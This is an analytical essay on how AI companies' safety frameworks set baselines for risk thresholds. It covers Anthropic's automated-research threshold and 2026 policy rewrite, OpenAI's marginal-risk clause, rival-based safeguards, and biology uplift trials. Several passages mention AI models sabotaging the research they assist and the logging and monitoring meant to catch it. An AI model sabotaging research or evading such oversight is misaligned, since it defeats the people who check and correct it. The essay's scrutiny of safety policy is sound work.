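Suppose AI doubles both the productivity of the people who improve algorithms and the progress they make. Assuming that progress doubles too is generous, since Anthropic points out that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its speed. Algorithms then improve 9-fold that year instead of 3-fold. Computing power still grows 3-fold, because better research does not directly produce more chips, so total progress is 27-fold, or 1.5 normal years. A company in this position would have crossed the threshold on one reading of the February sentence and be halfway there on the other. To reach 81-fold with the same supply of chips,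 algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

Anthropic said on its website that the April change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it describes the April edits as mostly clarifications but acknowledges "some substantive changes" to this threshold. The changelog's description seems more accurate.

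OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. At ninefold growth a year, five normal years of progress in one would be a 9⁵-fold increase, or about 59,000-fold. Using OpenAI's example, a model generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take 10 weeks at Anthropic's threshold and 4 at OpenAI's.

### The July 2026 decision

Version 3.4 gives two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress. For the second, it must also be plausible that automating research is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling and that continuing the trend would speed progress up further.

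The pace has to be double two different rates:

- the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, which is a counterfactual baseline;
- the fastest rate that it has seen over at least three generations of models without such contributions, which is a historical baseline.

Since the pace must be double both, the larger one decides. If g is the logarithm of a year's growth, the condition is

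g(actual) ≥ 2 × max[g(expected), g(fastest)].

Anthropic explained its reasoning in the July changelog. It had discussed what to do if overall progress were constant or slowing, yet far faster than it would be without advanced AI tools, and decided that this would not cross the threshold. The cases below use invented growth rates to illustrate the effect of this decision. The last two columns give the number of years of normal progress made in one year.

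| Case | Expected without AI | Fastest seen without AI | Actual | Against expected | Against fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up steady progress | 9× | 9× | 81× | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Other progress slows and AI makes up the loss | 3× | 9× | 9× | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Other progress slows and AI more than makes up the loss | 3× | 9× | 27× | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Developers buy far more chips | 27× | 9× | 81× | 1.3 | 2.0 |

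Only the first case crosses the threshold. With the counterfactual baseline alone, the second and third cases would also cross it. With the historical baseline alone, the fourth would meet the numerical test even though chips explain most of the speed. Anthropic would then need its separate condition about the cause to exclude this case.

Anthropic had the second case in mind. AI accounts for half of that year's progress, measured in logarithms, but the year would look ordinary to an outsider. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an ever-increasing pace. If a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling out AI's contribution, there is good reason to expect the pace to stay level.

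That is a fair reason to use a historical baseline if the worry is speed, because governments, employers and security teams have to adapt to the progress that actually happens, however slow it would have been otherwise. It is less persuasive if the worry is that a company depends on AI to do its research. Several of the protections that Anthropic attaches to the threshold concern oversight, such as logging all important development work and using AI to search the logs for signs of sabotage or badly aimed training. Those would also be useful against the risks of dependence. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, which should address some of those risks.

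Fisheries scientists faced a similar choice when they tested a target that changes with ocean conditions and a limit fixed at 20% of the original unfished stock. The fixed limit makes the fishing rule more protective, because a falling baseline would allow more fishing. Anthropic's rule would trigger sooner if its baseline could fall, so fixing the baseline at the historical rate makes that rule less protective.

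The historical rate isn't quite fixed either. The February version specified 2018 to 2024, but the July version refers to progress without "significant AI contributions" and gives no dates. This leaves Anthropic to decide when those contributions began, which is the most contentious question for a baseline meant to exclude AI. Suppose progress ran at 9-fold a year until 2024 and then at 15-fold a year for the next three generations of models. If Anthropic counts those generations as free of significant help from AI, the threshold rises from 81-fold to 225-fold. Replacing an average with the fastest sustained rate also raises the threshold.

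### Crossing the threshold in November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company amended the prospectus on 10 November to report that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

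The two statements are compatible because the rule lets Anthropic act on progress it expects. Like a buffer, it allows the company to respond before the doubling shows up in its results. But the response still depends partly on individual models. Version 3.4 requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report, the company's regular account of the dangers of its models, covers a model that has crossed the threshold. This requirement does not clearly apply to a decision about the company's overall pace when no current model has done so.

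METR, an outside evaluator, had already disagreed with Anthropic about the timing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and much other unpublished data. A historical baseline gives people a definite point of comparison, but they can still disagree about the present rate of progress and how much of it is due to AI.

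### Google DeepMind's "historical rates"

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, also has two thresholds for AI research, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of company frameworks. Only Acceleration Level 1 needs a baseline, because a model reaches it when it substantially accelerates AI progress beyond historical rates. A model reaches Automation Level 1 when it can fully automate the work of an AI research team.

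DeepMind's "historical rates" could mean the years before AI began to help with research, or everything up to last year. Suppose progress in 2024 counts as 1, and the next three years run at 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2. Progress in 2027 is then more than twice as fast as in 2024, but only about 1.3 times as fast as in 2026. Whether that is a substantial acceleration depends on which history DeepMind uses. A company could apply the phrase strictly, but it could also update its baseline every year without changing the wording of its framework. "Substantially" leaves more room for interpretation because it has no number attached, unlike Anthropic's doubling or OpenAI's one-fifth.

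### California's baseline

California's Senate Bill 53 has an exclusion for public information that covers textbooks but not rival AI models. The exclusion has no fixed date, so the law's baseline can rise as people publish more, but not as AI models make more information available. If a university press publishes a detailed laboratory manual in 2028, a model that repeats the manual falls under the exclusion from then on, whereas under OpenAI's 2021 baseline the model's help would still count.

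The exclusion for public information is narrower than it may sound, because it covers only information. A novice can find the steps of a procedure in a manual, but not an assessment of why their own experiment failed. OpenAI's Tier 2 includes this kind of troubleshooting, which a novice would otherwise get from an expert. A company that relied on the exclusion would have to show that its model supplied nothing beyond the public text.

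OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that California requires, so the company is now legally required to follow a framework that includes its 2021 baseline. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary, uses "catastrophic risk" there in its plain meaning rather than any statute's, and handles legal requirements in separate documents. It can therefore change that policy, including its example of 2023, more freely.

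California law puts some pressure on companies that want to change the baseline year in a threshold. According to Zhu, a developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days, but the law does not define "material". Moving a baseline from 2021 to 2024 would surely qualify, since it changes which models cross the threshold. It is less clear whether deleting a year that appears only as an example would qualify.

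A justification also doesn't have to list what changed. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In 64% of the material changes, the company's account did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. These figures cover commitments of every kind, and they depend on coding by an AI model that Zhu checked, with no second human coder. Even so, they suggest that someone who wants to know whether a baseline has moved should compare the documents directly.

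Anthropic's changes are easier to trace than most because it publishes marked-up copies of most of its recent revisions, though not of the February 2026 rewrite. These copies show that it removed the years 2018 to 2024 between versions 3.0 and 3.4.

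## AI models compared with current tools, earlier models and competitors

In their February 2025 frameworks, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta compared a new model with whatever else was available at the time, so their baselines rise as AI improves. Other developers use rolling baselines for narrower decisions, such as whether a model needs a full assessment or whether to keep a safeguard that a rival has not adopted.

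### Tools already on the market

Microsoft considers a model's "marginal capability uplift" over other tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models". Amazon looks for material uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools", but doesn't specify whether other companies' models count as tools. Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Williams and colleagues compared the texts in October 2025 and found it unclear how Meta applies this test.

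The three wordings can lead to different results for the same model. Suppose 45% of novices succeed with a new model, 30% with the best open-weight model, and 38% with a rival's closed model whose safeguards have been bypassed, and that the threshold is a 10-point gain. Measured against the open model, as in Microsoft's wording, the gain is 15 points, which crosses the threshold. If Amazon counts the closed model with its safeguards bypassed, the gain is 7 points, which does not. Under Meta's wording, the company could argue that an attacker would have succeeded with one of the other two models, so the new one does not uniquely enable anything.

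Open-weight models are the easiest to justify including in a baseline, because an attacker who removes their safeguards gets roughly the capabilities that testers measure.

Each company's baseline also depends on what the others release. Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it chooses how to release a model below its critical threshold. Williams and colleagues point out that this may lead Meta to choose lighter safeguards, and that other companies may then compare their own models with Meta's. If Meta publishes a model's weights because the benefits seem large, Microsoft's baseline for risk rises.

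### How quickly open models catch up

The speed of an open-weight baseline depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the gap was about three months on average. If open models reach the leading closed model's level after L months, the baseline is B(t) = C(t − L), and the trigger fires when

C(t) − C(t − L) ≥ d.

Comparing new models with open ones is a case of the lagging baseline from the seven-model example, where the lag is the time open developers take to catch up. Suppose the seven models are the leading closed models and come out three months apart. With a lag of a year, the 10-point trigger fires at model 3, as it does with a fixed baseline. With a lag of six months, it fires at model 4. With a lag of three months, it never fires, because each new model is compared with an open equivalent of the one before.

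The faster open models catch up, the less a closed developer has to do under this rule. But faster catching up is worse for safety, because dangerous abilities reach everyone sooner and without protections. A closed developer could fairly reply that its safeguards would delay this by only three months. That is a reason to doubt how much safeguards on closed models can achieve, but the closed model is no less dangerous during those months, and the delay may matter if defenders use it to fix software or improve screening.

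### The gpt-oss release

OpenAI had to make this comparison for its own open models in August 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In OpenAI's usual tests, the larger model stayed below the levels that would indicate High capability. Because anyone who downloads a model can train it further, OpenAI also simulated an attacker by training the larger model on biology tasks with web browsing, and on hacking challenges. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such decisions, concluded that even this version did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The retrained model also did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High.

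OpenAI then asked whether the release would advance what people could already do with open models, and gave its biology tests to several existing ones, including DeepSeek's R1. On most tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase open models' biological abilities but was unlikely to advance them significantly.

The two standards agreed, so the case gives little idea of what OpenAI would do if they conflicted. They could easily conflict, because the High threshold in biology is measured against the tools of 2021, and a future open model might be far better than those tools but no better than its open competitors.

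The evidence was also indirect, because OpenAI compared the models' test scores rather than comparing novices using gpt-oss with novices using R1. Once released, gpt-oss became part of the baseline, so a developer whose model slightly exceeded it could truthfully repeat OpenAI's conclusion.

### Earlier models

Full assessments take time, and companies don't want to repeat them for every small update. They decide when to run one by comparing the new model with one they have already assessed. This rolling baseline determines whether a company fully assesses a model, not how dangerous the model must be before the company acts.

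Anthropic's policy used to set a numerical margin for reassessing models. From October 2024 it called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, a limit that had previously been three months. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes log 4 / log 9 of a year, or about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. At double that pace, 81-fold a year, the increase takes less than four months, so the margin called for more frequent assessments when progress was faster.

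Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses a qualitative comparison. The company publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. It also has 30 days to publish one if an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than the models it has analysed.

Comparing a new model with the last model analysed is much safer than comparing it with the last model released, because small increases add up until they reach the margin. In the seven-model example, suppose "significantly" means 10 points and the developer has analysed only model 1, with which 8% of novices succeed. Models 2 and 3 are 4 and 9 points above it, so they need no new analysis. Model 4 is 15 points above it, so it does need one. That analysis raises the baseline to 23%, so model 5 needs no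 analysis, but model 6, at 38%, does. Comparing each model with the previous release would never have triggered an analysis, because each increase is less than 10 points.

Anthropic's Risk Reports also cover every publicly released model every three to six months, however small the improvement. They estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, without subtracting a baseline. The rolling comparison can therefore delay an analysis by a few months but not prevent it.

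Anthropic briefly had a fixed version of the same rule. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. Opus 4.6 got one in February 2026. Under such a rule the baseline stays at Opus 4.5, so nearly every later flagship model would need a report.

OpenAI's framework covers new deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. If a model did not cross the High threshold, smaller versions of it and versions with extra training ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe they are significantly more capable. This avoids a lot of unnecessary testing, but it relies on someone noticing the increase in capability before running the tests that would measure it.

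The European Union's Code of Practice has a more detailed test for whether a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the risk in question. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date tests, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other change that would raise the risk. If the model passes, the developer can skip some of the work, including some outside evaluation.

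The Code also limits which models can serve as the reference. The reference must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have gone through the full assessment with acceptable results. In either case, the developer must know enough about how it works. A model that passed only because it resembled another has not had the full assessment, so it can't become the next reference. This prevents a chain in which each model passes because it is about as safe as the one before it.

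Being on the market before the Code is a weaker qualification, because it doesn't show that anyone assessed the model thoroughly. The Code partly makes up for this by barring a model from serving as a reference model if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

OpenAI relies on this provision in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Every six months it decides whether to update the report on its most capable models, and it can skip the update if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It can also skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, since that model's own report would presumably replace the update.

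### Rivals with weaker safeguards

Some companies also let a competitor's weaker safeguards influence their own, which Williams and colleagues find unusual outside AI. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax the airline's safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Their closest parallel is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if many already hold the same virus, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

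OpenAI added its clause in April 2025 under the heading "marginal risk". The clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. The change must "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support the claim that it is more protective. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that it judged a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

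The requirement to stay more protective than competitors limits a race to the bottom. If safeguards were scored out of 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4. A rival with the same clause could not then cite OpenAI's drop as a reason to go lower, because it would have to stay above 4 and is already at 3. Two companies with this clause therefore cannot keep pushing each other down. A third company without it can still pull both down to just above its own level, however low that is.

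When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on other companies' models and public evidence about their safeguards. The conditions in the marginal-risk clause apply to adjusting the required level of safeguards. They do not obviously apply to a judgement that existing safeguards are sufficient because the baseline risk is already high.

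A rival model's abilities are hard to confirm. Companies' public descriptions of their models may be incomplete or exaggerated, as Williams and colleagues observe, and even a developer's tests of its own model can be inconclusive. If OpenAI believed an exaggerated account of a rival's abilities, it would set the baseline too high and relax its safeguards without good reason.

Google DeepMind has reduced the role of competitors' practices in its framework. Under the February 2025 version, adoption of its protocols could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that provision in September but kept a narrower one on security, meaning the protection of model weights against theft. This allows it to adjust the security level for a model that lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security".

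That exception makes sense if the other model's weights are free to download, since nobody needs to steal them. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU Code seems to accept this reasoning for security measured against open models, but it is less clear whether a company may use it to relax other safeguards. "Publicly available" could also describe a closed model that anyone can use through a website. A thief would still have to break into the rival company to get that model's weights, and might prefer to steal from both companies.

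### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic has always taken rivals into account in its policy, but has given them a larger role over time. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading for imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then press the US government to regulate.

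These were exceptions to a firm rule. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, in the original policy, this meant pausing if the company could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

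Version 3.0 dropped this rule in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. Its reason is a collective action problem, in which each party's effort achieves little unless others make it too. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

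Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, the research organisation RAND says it is "currently not possible" to meet a security standard against top-priority attacks by the most capable states.

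Only some of these arguments support comparing a company with its rivals. If tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company can act before it is sure, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The ambiguity would remain even if every rival were careful. The argument that some promises are impossible to keep is stronger, because a company that makes such a promise will eventually be pushed to break it or to define its terms so that keeping it is easy. Anthropic says it considered defining its future safety levels that way but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of its policy.

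The policy keeps some unilateral commitments. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections it introduced in May 2025 to keep its models from helping with known weapons. These include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers), which must be at least as robust as the initial set. This baseline for safeguards is fixed, so it does not drop if a competitor's safeguards are weaker.

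### When rivals' behaviour makes the rules stricter

An appendix to the policy contains the promises that depend on competitors, all of which commit Anthropic to doing more. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, but the promise to match a competitor's better safeguard has no such condition.

| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's commitment |
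|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all those with highly capable models, now or soon, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
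| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The last row resembles the European transport rule because its baseline rises as protections improve. It also fits the strategy that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few recruits did so, other companies became much more interested in the practice.

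The table leaves out the situation that Anthropic wrote the new policy for. If Anthropic and four rivals all have highly capable models and one rival is careless, neither commitment to delay applies, even if the other three are careful. The commitment in the second row therefore depends on the least careful company in the group, which is also the one Anthropic can influence least.

The policies also differ in what happens when a company lacks information about its competitors. OpenAI must confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker before it can relax its own, so the stricter rule stays in place until it does. Anthropic's commitments to delay take effect only if it has clear or strong evidence, and it expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. New Zealand's fisheries rule is closer to OpenAI's, since a rebuilding plan stays in force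 until managers are 70% sure that the stock has recovered.

Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and wrote in its July policy that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table does not cover. These promises may have become less hypothetical in November, when the company reported that it had met the AI research threshold because of the progress it expected. If it will soon have a highly capable model, its obligation to delay now depends largely on what it knows about its competitors.

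### Arguments over the change

Whether the collective action argument works depends on the danger. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, and each company's safeguards cut novices' success from 38% to 12%. If one company drops its safeguards, a novice attacker who knows this will use that model and succeed 38% of the time, whatever the other two do. Anthropic's argument is strong in this case, though Williams and colleagues question several of its assumptions.

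The argument against one company pausing alone is weaker for accidents inside a company, such as a model sabotaging the research it is supposed to help with. Suppose three companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this way. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99³, or just under 3%. If one company pauses, the chance falls to just under 2%, even if the others carry on as before. Pausing alone might still do harm in other ways, for example if the careful company's research would have made the others safer. But the argument then depends on the value of that research, which is much harder to estimate than the risk removed.

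Defenders of the rewrite also say that the old policy was never as binding as it looked, because Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old policy's text supports this, and it is less absolute than Anthropic's own account, which describes a commitment made "without regard to" what other developers did. Still, a company that invokes an exception must explain why the conditions for it are met, which is harder than following a rule that no longer calls for a pause.

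In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the rewrite in a list of criticisms of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin wrote that the new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker document to comply with the law, and that it had no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

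Amodei replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility, and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including strict biological safeguards and support for California's Senate Bill 53. Mowshowitz credits the company for these, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced it to make several of them.

Anthropic has unilaterally delayed releases since February, which suggests that dropping its general promise to do so did not end the practice. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held its Mythos model back for four months. On 30 November, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, whereas under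 the old rule outsiders could have asked whether the required protections were in place.

### Has anyone lowered safeguards because of a rival?

Anthropic's rewrite loosened a promise and cited competitors as the reason, but it cited them only in general and did not remove a safeguard already in use. Its July policy says that the situation Anthropic fears, in which one company pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

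OpenAI had an obvious occasion to consider its clause in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it announced stronger safeguards for the release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A rival without such monitoring would have a cost advantage, so the pressure to use the clause is likely to grow if the revised framework keeps it.

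Outsiders would probably learn if OpenAI used the clause, because the company has to disclose it. Anthropic must likewise explain in its Risk Reports any decision to go ahead that rests partly on the risk from other companies' models. It is harder to tell whether outsiders would learn of such decisions at Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, because their frameworks give little detail about how they make the comparison. A company whose threshold already includes rivals' models in the baseline may never need to lower a safeguard, because it can find that its model adds little to what is available, conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold, and release it without the safeguard.

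## Measuring uplift when the control group already uses AI

A company that says its model adds little has to know how well people would do without it. The most direct evidence comes from an uplift study, a randomised experiment much like a drug trial.

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers described in a threshold, such as novices with a basic technical education, and randomly divide them into two groups. The control group gets baseline tools, usually internet search, and the assisted group gets the same tools plus the model, often with its safeguards removed. Both groups have the same amount of time to do a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task or write a plan for it. Graders mark the work, ideally without knowing who had the model, and the researchers compare the groups.

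Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may also be more able or more motivated. It spreads such people evenly between groups only when the groups are large. If one member of an eight-person group scores 91% instead of 51%, the group's average rises by five points.

A framework may set its baseline at 2021 or 2023, but a trial's baseline is whatever the control group uses and knows.

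### Early trials

OpenAI published one of the first uplift studies in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave half of each group internet access and the other half internet access plus GPT-4. The participants with GPT-4 scored less than one point higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale. The difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, which guards against chance findings.

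*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that uplift studies apply such corrections leniently, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. It also recommends enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, though few studies come close. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) offers a rule of thumb for sizing the assisted group based on the attacker's persistence. If an attacker has a 1 in 20 chance of giving up after each failure, the group should have about 20 people.

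Anthropic also ran a laboratory pilot in 2024, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people followed basic protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but the internet-only group did surprisingly well on every task, which left the model little room to help.

Trials were still rare a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) counted one at Anthropic and none at DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. The count evidently leaves out OpenAI's 2024 study.

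### Trials in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has published the most results, from two kinds of written task. In the planning trials, people without specialist knowledge drafted a plan for acquiring a weapon, and in the virology trials, PhD-level experts wrote a laboratory protocol. The scores are average marks on a marking scheme, not success rates. For the virology trials, Anthropic gave the assisted score and its ratio to the control score, so dividing the assisted score by the ratio gives the approximate control score.

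| Trial | Model | Control score | Score with model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, outside contractors | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 50% | about 2.1× |
| Planning, Anthropic staff | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 57% | about 2.1× |
| Planning, outside contractors | Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.70× |
| Planning, outside contractors | Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53× |
| Virology, experts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 31% | 40% | 1.32× |
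| Virology, experts | Claude Opus 4 | about 27% | 50% | 1.82× |
| Virology, experts | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 34% | 67% | 1.97× |

These figures are less precise than they look. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials, Anthropic reported a spread of about 20 points either side of the assisted groups' averages, and one employee scored 91%. Uplift also depends on the marking scheme. After Deloitte updated it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift in the planning trial was 1.53× instead of 2.1×, a larger difference than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 under the new scheme.

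A high score also doesn't mean the plan would work. Every participant in the Opus 4 planning trial made at least one critical mistake. But the trials give people only a couple of days, whereas Anthropic's threshold at the time was based on attackers with funding and up to a year, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025).

For the virology trial of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic set two warning levels in advance, an uplift above 2× or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. The model came close to both, with 1.97× and 5.8 failures. Anthropic considered the levels highly conservative because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol useless.

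Anthropic ran two more uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of that model's system card, experts using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures in the virology trial, compared with 6.6 for experts using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. If the marking scheme was the same as for Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview crossed the warning level for failures.

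### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

Written trials don't test the manual skills that laboratory work requires. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of those skills, run in the summer of 2025. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund it. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and worked without guidance on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus.

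The 77 people in the assisted group could use current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Four of them (5.2%) finished the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 controls (6.6%). The ratio of success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with the models cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

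Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, a step they decided on after seeing the data. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Assisted participants were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

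Anthropic originally meant its thresholds of 2.8× and 5× for real-world trials like this one, and the top of that interval falls just below 2.8×. This is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work at a computer. Its 57 novices answered hard biology questions and did programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Their accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. On three of the four question sets that had specialists' scores, novices with AI beat specialists who had only the internet.

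Both results can be right. A model that explains a procedure well doesn't necessarily help someone with unsteady hands carry it out. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because techniques are easier to learn by watching.

The largest trial tested a wider range of weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports on 527 teams that played attackers and were assigned to three groups, and 67 specialists judged their work. Uplift was below the threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological weapons. Biology was the least concerning area.

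### AI in the control group

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting uplift tests, describes two ways the control group can be exposed to AI. Search engines now include AI, and many of the pages they find contain AI-written text. Participants can also use a chatbot at home after the session, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't buy the experimental drug.

Researchers have taken different precautions to keep controls from using AI. Zhang and colleagues told controls to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. They logged use of their own AI platform but could not rule out AI use elsewhere. Hong and colleagues supplied laptops and phones, blocked AI tools with firewalls and forbade homework. Even so, four of the 76 controls admitted using AI for up to a quarter of the sessions. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions, but other controls may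 have used AI without admitting it.

A little hidden AI use can have a large effect on a ratio. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without AI and 30% with it, and that a share s of the controls secretly use the model and benefit fully. The control group's success rate becomes 5% + 25s, and the measured gain is

(1 − s) × 25 percentage points.

| Controls who secretly use the model | Control success | Gain | Ratio |
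|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25 points | 6.0 |
| 4% | 6% | 24 points | 5.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 20 points | 3.0 |
| 50% | 17.5% | 12.5 points | 1.7 |
| All | 30% | 0 points | 1.0 |

If one person in 25 in the control group breaks the rules and uses AI, a sixfold uplift drops to fivefold, while the gain in percentage points hardly changes. Researchers who know the share of controls who cheat, s, can correct for it by dividing the measured gain by 1 − s. They rarely know it, and the people who cheat may differ from those who don't.

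Firewalls don't remove what participants learned before the trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* expects most participants to be college students who already know AI systems. Hong and colleagues gave everyone, including the eventual controls, four hours of chatbot training before assigning the groups. Ten participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues alternated between tasks with and without AI, so anything they learned from a model in one task could help them in the next.

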